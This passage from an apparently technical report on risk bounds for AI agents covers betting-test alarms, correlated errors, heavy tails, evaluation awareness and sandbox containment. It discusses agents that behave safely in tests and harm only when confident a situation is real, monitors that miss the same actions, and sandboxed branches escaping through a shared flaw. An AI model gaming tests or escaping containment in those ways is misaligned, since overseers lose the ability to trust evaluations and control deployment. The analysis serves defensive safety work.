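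The operator can also accept more false alarms to shorten the delay. Setting the alarm at 100 instead of 20 lowers the false-alarm limit from 5% to 1%, but the logarithm of the wealth then has to rise about 54% further. With the alarm at 2, a single failure in the first 22 actions would trigger it, and the false-alarm limit would be 50%. That limit is too high for testing a scientific claim, but it may be sensible for an agent that can do irreversible damage, if a false alarm leads only to a review.

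### Responses that keep the guarantee valid

Stopping the agent, or taking away its permissions, is always valid, whether at the alarm or earlier.

Each restart of the test adds to the chance of a false alarm. If a test restarts ten times with a 5% false-alarm limit each time, and the stretches are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach about 40%. To keep the total at 5%, the operator can divide it among the stretches in decreasing shares, as with the allowances for irreversible harm. The alarm levels are then 40 for the first stretch, 120 for the second and 240 for the third. Khosravi and Huo do something similar when they discard old certifications. By the tenth restart, a threshold needs at least 417 correct answers in a row instead of 239.

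If the employee excludes a failure from the record after the fact, a test that looks for failures raises fewer false alarms but may miss a real change. In Khosravi and Huo's method, where wealth is evidence of safety, excluding failures can lead to certifying an unsafe threshold.

If an operator intervenes by handing the task to a stronger model, the theorem from Chen and colleagues doesn't cover what the monitor does afterwards, because they learn their rules from runs in which nobody intervened.

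A fallback system with a valid certificate of its own can take over after an alarm, but its bound starts from the state it inherits. For the backlog of wrongly deleted messages, the certificate was $2^{x-20}$ at a backlog of $x$. If the alarm comes when the backlog is 15, the bound starts at 3%, compared with about one in a million for an empty backlog. The operator could calculate in advance the highest backlog from which the fallback still meets the allowance, and switch to the fallback at that point even if the test has not raised an alarm.

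Repairing and redeploying the agent is the least developed option. The repaired agent is a new system, so the operator has to establish its caps again, and the old test's wealth is evidence only about the old agent. Giacobbe and colleagues leave procedures for repair after an alarm to future work.

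## How the assumptions fail, and how to notice

Every bound so far depends on assumptions that can't be checked mathematically, and some of them can fail without triggering an alarm. The table lists these assumptions by method, with the sign that could reveal each failure and what remains true after it.

| Method | What it assumes | How a breach would show in data | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
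| Markov's inequality | The cap on the expected total is right | Totals from many runs average more than the cap | The same bound with the corrected average |
| Allowances for each step | Every cap holds after every history | Near misses outnumber what the caps allow | The bound plus the expected excess over the caps |
| Azuma–Hoeffding | Each change stays within its range, and the drift is never positive | A change outside the range, or a steady rise | A weaker bound, if the extra drift has a known limit |
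| Freedman and Poisson-type | Caps on the mean or variance, and on the largest loss | A loss above the limit, or a total far ahead of the caps | Markov's bound, if the expected total is right |
| Ruin bound | Drift is negative after every history, and large jumps are rare | The score stays high instead of falling back | A bound for a finite run, if the upward drift has a known limit |
| Barrier certificate | The model is right, or the drift condition holds after every history | A betting test on the drift raises an alarm | The finite-run bound with a larger $c$ |
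| Worst plausible theory | Realizability | Outcomes that every theory considers very unlikely | No guarantee |
| Caps from clean tests | Transport | More failures in deployment than the caps allow | The limit for the test conditions |
| Betting test | The record is accurate, and each stake precedes its result | A second reviewer finds failures missing from the record | The false-alarm limit, if the record only omits failures |

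Summing per-action caps tolerates errors better than a Poisson-type bound does. If an agent takes 50 risky actions, each capped at 0.02%, the total is 1%. If the true hazard of ten of those actions is 0.05%, the bound rises only to 1.3%. In the earlier example with 10,000 actions, a mean 1.5 times the cap raised the Poisson-type bound from 2.4 in a million to 0.30%, more than a thousandfold.

### Shared causes

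Caps can be right on average and still fail after particular histories because several steps share a cause, as with the agent that sometimes finds an approach that works at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the smallest case, with two milestones and two attempts, in which the agent keeps its progress. In a fraction $r$ of campaigns, a hidden factor, perhaps a password left in a shared file, makes every attempt succeed, and in the rest every attempt fails.

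The agent completes the task whenever the hidden factor is present, which happens with probability $r$. A test of either milestone from a fresh start also succeeds with probability $r$, so multiplying the two rates gives $r^2$ instead.

If $r$ is 1%, the true risk is 1% but the product is 0.01%. The cap fails after the first success, because the chance of passing the next milestone is then 100% instead of 1%.

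A much weaker connection also matters. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard formula for two yes/no events with correlation $\rho$. If each has probability $r$, the chance of both is

$$r^2 + \rho\, r(1-r) .$$

With $r$ at 1% and a correlation of only 0.1, the chance is 0.11%, which is 11 times the product.

Testing each milestone alone can't reveal the correlation. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result by Bishop and Povyakalo that allows any dependence between the parts of a system. With forty failed tests at each of the four milestones, this result limits the chance of completing the task in a single pass to about 9%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit was 0.006% with caps that hold after every history. Testing whole runs, as described earlier, avoids the problem.

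#### Evidence from language-model agents

Lin and colleagues measured how errors depend on each other in agents that do simulated household tasks. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 512 episodes of up to 50 steps and counted a step as correct if it took the agent no further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicts that 49% of episodes would get that far without an error, but 62% did. For all 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

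This dependence helps an operator who wants to avoid any error, because fewer runs contain one. It would increase the risk if the steps were milestones towards a dangerous goal, because the chance of completing all 50 would be twice the product of the per-step probabilities.

Part of the gap arises because some games are easier than others. When Lin and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same game, a correlation remained, ranging from 0.04 under the most lenient definition of a correct step to 0.40 under the strictest. In another experiment, a different model answered chains of separate questions, and the correlation was close to zero in three of four conditions. Dependence therefore seems strongest when later steps build on earlier ones.

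An operator can't rely on the agent to report the problem. In the 201 episodes with an error, the agent's stated confidence averaged 86% at the first error, and only 10% of those episodes succeeded.

Different models also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed among the wrong answers. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

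This measure describes what two models answer when both are wrong. It can't be used to estimate $\rho$ for an agent and its monitor, because that requires knowing how often both are wrong at once. It does weaken the case for treating agreement between models as independent confirmation.

#### Counting without independence

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's plan pass three checks, one on the user's intent and the rules, one on the state of the world, and one on the physical execution. If each check holds with probability 99% and safety needs all three, the union bound gives a probability of at least 97% that all hold, however the failures depend on each other. The bound needs only the three separate rates, but the paper lists estimating such rates from dependent data as an open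 problem.

Suppose three monitors each miss 1% of harmful actions, and an action gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses were independent, a harmful action would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. The separate rates alone guarantee only that the chance is at most 1%, because all three monitors might miss the same actions. The operator can justify a tighter bound by testing the monitors together on the same harmful actions, or by making one of them a fixed rule, such as a limit on messages per hour, that doesn't share the other monitors' weaknesses.

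#### A floor under the total risk

A shared defect also limits how safe a system can become through improvements to its parts. Wang considers a tree of agents with a defect that is present with probability $\gamma$ and then always causes a catastrophe. If the chance of harm without the defect is $R$, the total is

$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)R \ \ge\ \gamma .$$

In the earlier tree, where each agent with authority had an average of 0.6 children with authority, $R$ was 0.0025% when each agent caused harm with probability 0.001%. If $\gamma$ is 0.1%, $R + \gamma$ is 0.1025%. Making every agent ten times less likely to cause harm lowers this total only to 0.10025%.

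Because the defect is either present or absent for the whole run, the operator can deduct $\gamma$ from the allowance once, before the first action. The caps on single actions then need to hold only when the defect is absent.

### Heavy-tailed losses

The Freedman and Poisson-type bounds need a limit on the loss from one step. A loss has a *heavy tail* if the probability of very large values falls so slowly that the exponential-moment method fails. Suppose each of 10,000 actions causes a loss with probability one in 3,000, and a loss that occurs exceeds any size $y \ge 1$ with probability $y^{-1.5}$. These losses average 3, so the expected total is 10, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 30.

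The method needs the average of $e^{\lambda X}$ for some positive $\lambda$. With this distribution the average is infinite for every such $\lambda$, because $e^{\lambda y}$ grows faster than any power of $y$ shrinks. No exponential bound exists, but several weaker results remain:

- Markov's inequality still bounds the chance of reaching 30 by 33%, because it needs only the expected total.
- The operator can treat losses above 8 separately. The chance of any such loss is at most 14.7%, and the Poisson-type bound for the smaller losses is 6.0%, so the chance of reaching 30 is at most 20.7%.
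- No method can give a bound below about 2%, because that is the chance that a single loss exceeds 30. With losses of at most 1, the bound was 2.4 in a million.

Raising the threshold helps much less than it does for bounded losses. The chance that one loss exceeds 300 is 0.064%, only about 32 times lower than the chance that it exceeds 30. If the exponent were 1 or less instead of 1.5, the average loss would be infinite and Markov's inequality would give no useful bound. The operator could still bound the chance that each loss exceeds a given size and add up those bounds.

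The problem is unlikely to show up in a short log. If the 10,000 actions take a month, there is a 78% chance that a year passes without a loss above 30, although such losses make up 18% of the expected total. One warning sign is a single loss that accounts for a large part of the total recorded so far.

The best remedy is a hard limit on the loss from one step. If outside software stops any action once it has caused a loss of 3, the Poisson-type bound for a threshold of 30 falls to 0.04%. The limit has to come from a control, such as a payment cap or a restriction on how many files an action can touch, rather than from the largest loss in the log.

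#### Jumps near a critical point

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes how heavy tails might arise in AI systems. In its model, a parameter such as the available computing resources or the strength of attacks on the system varies at random. When the parameter passes a critical value, the system jumps from near a safe state to a distant one, causing a loss that depends on the size of the jump. Perrier concludes that the losses follow a power law, and that bounding the chance of an extreme loss effectively means bounding the chance that the parameter passes the critical value.

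The theorem requires the jump to grow without bound as the parameter approaches the critical value from above. In Perrier's worked example, the jump instead starts small and grows with the square root of the distance past that value. If the loss is the square of the jump, it is proportional to the distance, and a normally distributed parameter would not produce a heavy tail.

The loss has a heavy tail if the jump is unlimited. For example, suppose the loss is one divided by the distance past the critical value, and the parameter has a 1% chance of landing within 1 unit above that value, with every point in that unit equally likely. The probability of a loss above 100 is then one in 10,000, and the average loss is infinite.

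Perrier's model is a toy with no data, and the paper was still under review. Perrier advises finding such parameters and keeping them well away from the critical value, which is sensible whether or not the theorem holds. Until someone finds them, a long history of small changes is little evidence of how large the next one will be.

### Agents that recognise a test

The transport assumption fails if an agent behaves better when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests. Each model read 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and answered several questions about which kind each one was. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, and guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed-source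 models the newest scored highest.

The measurement itself can be unreliable. Questions that work well for one model can work badly for another, and using a fixed set lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The models also judged real transcripts differently depending on which AI had written them.

Li and colleagues measure an ability that an agent may have without using. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. In some experiments, models seldom say that they recognise a test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the rate of saying so was below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very low rates, but treats them as a lower bound on recognition,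 since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened this awareness. In some, this changed how often the model acted covertly or unsafely, though the size and direction of the change differed between models. In another, on open-weight reasoning models, it had at most a small effect on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

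#### What recognition does to a cap

The worst case is an agent that causes harm only when it is confident that the situation is real. Suppose it scores how real each situation seems, and its scores for tests and for real situations follow bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.89. If it sets its threshold so high that only 1% of tests pass as real, about 28% of real situations will pass, so the harm rate in deployment will be about 28 times the rate in tests.

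If tests put an upper bound of one in a million on the hazard, the deployed hazard could be 28 in a million, and the chance of harm over 10,000 actions could be 24% rather than 1%. With an AUROC of 0.76, the deployed hazard could be about 9 times the bound. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown that a current model follows such a strategy. More trials of the same kind wouldn't correct the error, because the agent would recognise them too.

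Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Because the researchers had built the hidden behaviour themselves, the result is weaker evidence about behaviour that nobody knows to look for.

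Testing in deployment avoids the need to imitate real use. The operator lets the agent do its ordinary work, holds each risky action until someone has reviewed it, and counts the ones that would have caused harm. An agent that takes 5,000 actions a month would need 50 years to produce three million harmless ones, but a fleet of 1,000 would need about 18 days. The agent could still notice the delay before its actions take effect, so the holding period has to be permanent or the same for every agent in use.

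### Containment that fails

Wang's rule assumes that a sandboxed branch can't cause the harm, so it deducts nothing from the risk allowance for these branches. If each of 1,000 sandboxed branches has a one in 100,000 chance of escaping and causing harm, together they add up to 1 percentage point of risk that the rule doesn't count. With an allowance of 1%, the total risk could then be as high as 2%.

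One flaw can also open many sandboxes at once. Suppose a configuration error lets 1,000 supposedly isolated branches exchange messages and files through a shared folder. Their escapes then share a cause, so the operator can't multiply their escape probabilities as if they were independent. The branches can also combine their knowledge and permissions, which a cap based on one branch's permissions doesn't cover.

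The same error could be present while the company tests the agents, so the failure allowance must also cover the risk of an escape during testing. If each trial has a one in 10 million chance of an escape, three million trials have a 26% chance of at least one.

A breach of containment is easy to test for if the operator records traffic from outside the sandbox. The assumption being tested is that the chance of unauthorised contact is zero, so a betting test loses no wealth on steps without contact, however much it stakes. The first contact can therefore trigger the alarm immediately. The test detects an escape only after it has happened, and it works only if the agents can't alter the record.

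The operator can prepare for an escape by limiting what an escaped agent could do. Sandboxes shouldn't contain working passwords or customer data, and limiting how many agents run at once also limits how many can escape through the same flaw. The operator should also deduct an amount from the allowance for the risk that the sandbox itself fails.

### An allowance for model error

All these failures can go into one extra term. Let $\delta$ be the bound when the assumptions hold, $\gamma$ the chance that at least one of them fails, and $q$ a cap on the chance of harm if that happens. Then

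$$P(\text{harm}) \le \delta + \gamma q .$$

Without outside controls, $q$ may be close to 1. In that case, if $\gamma$ is 1%, a bound of 2.4 in a million becomes just over 1%, and a sharper inequality would barely lower it.

The hard part is finding a value for $\gamma$. One way is to use the record of earlier deployments. If an operator has checked 50 comparable deployments and found that every assumption held each time, the 95% upper limit on $\gamma$ is about 6%. This calculation treats the next deployment as another draw from the same group, which is doubtful for a more capable agent, and it doesn't account for failures that the checks couldn't detect.

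Hard limits make the term smaller by lowering $q$. With $\gamma$ at 6% and $\delta$ at 0.1%, the total stays at or below 1% if $q$ is at most 15%. That value is usable only if the control enforcing it doesn't fail for the same reason as the other assumptions. A mail server that holds outgoing messages can meet this condition if the agent has no access to its settings, but a second language model that reviews the messages may not.
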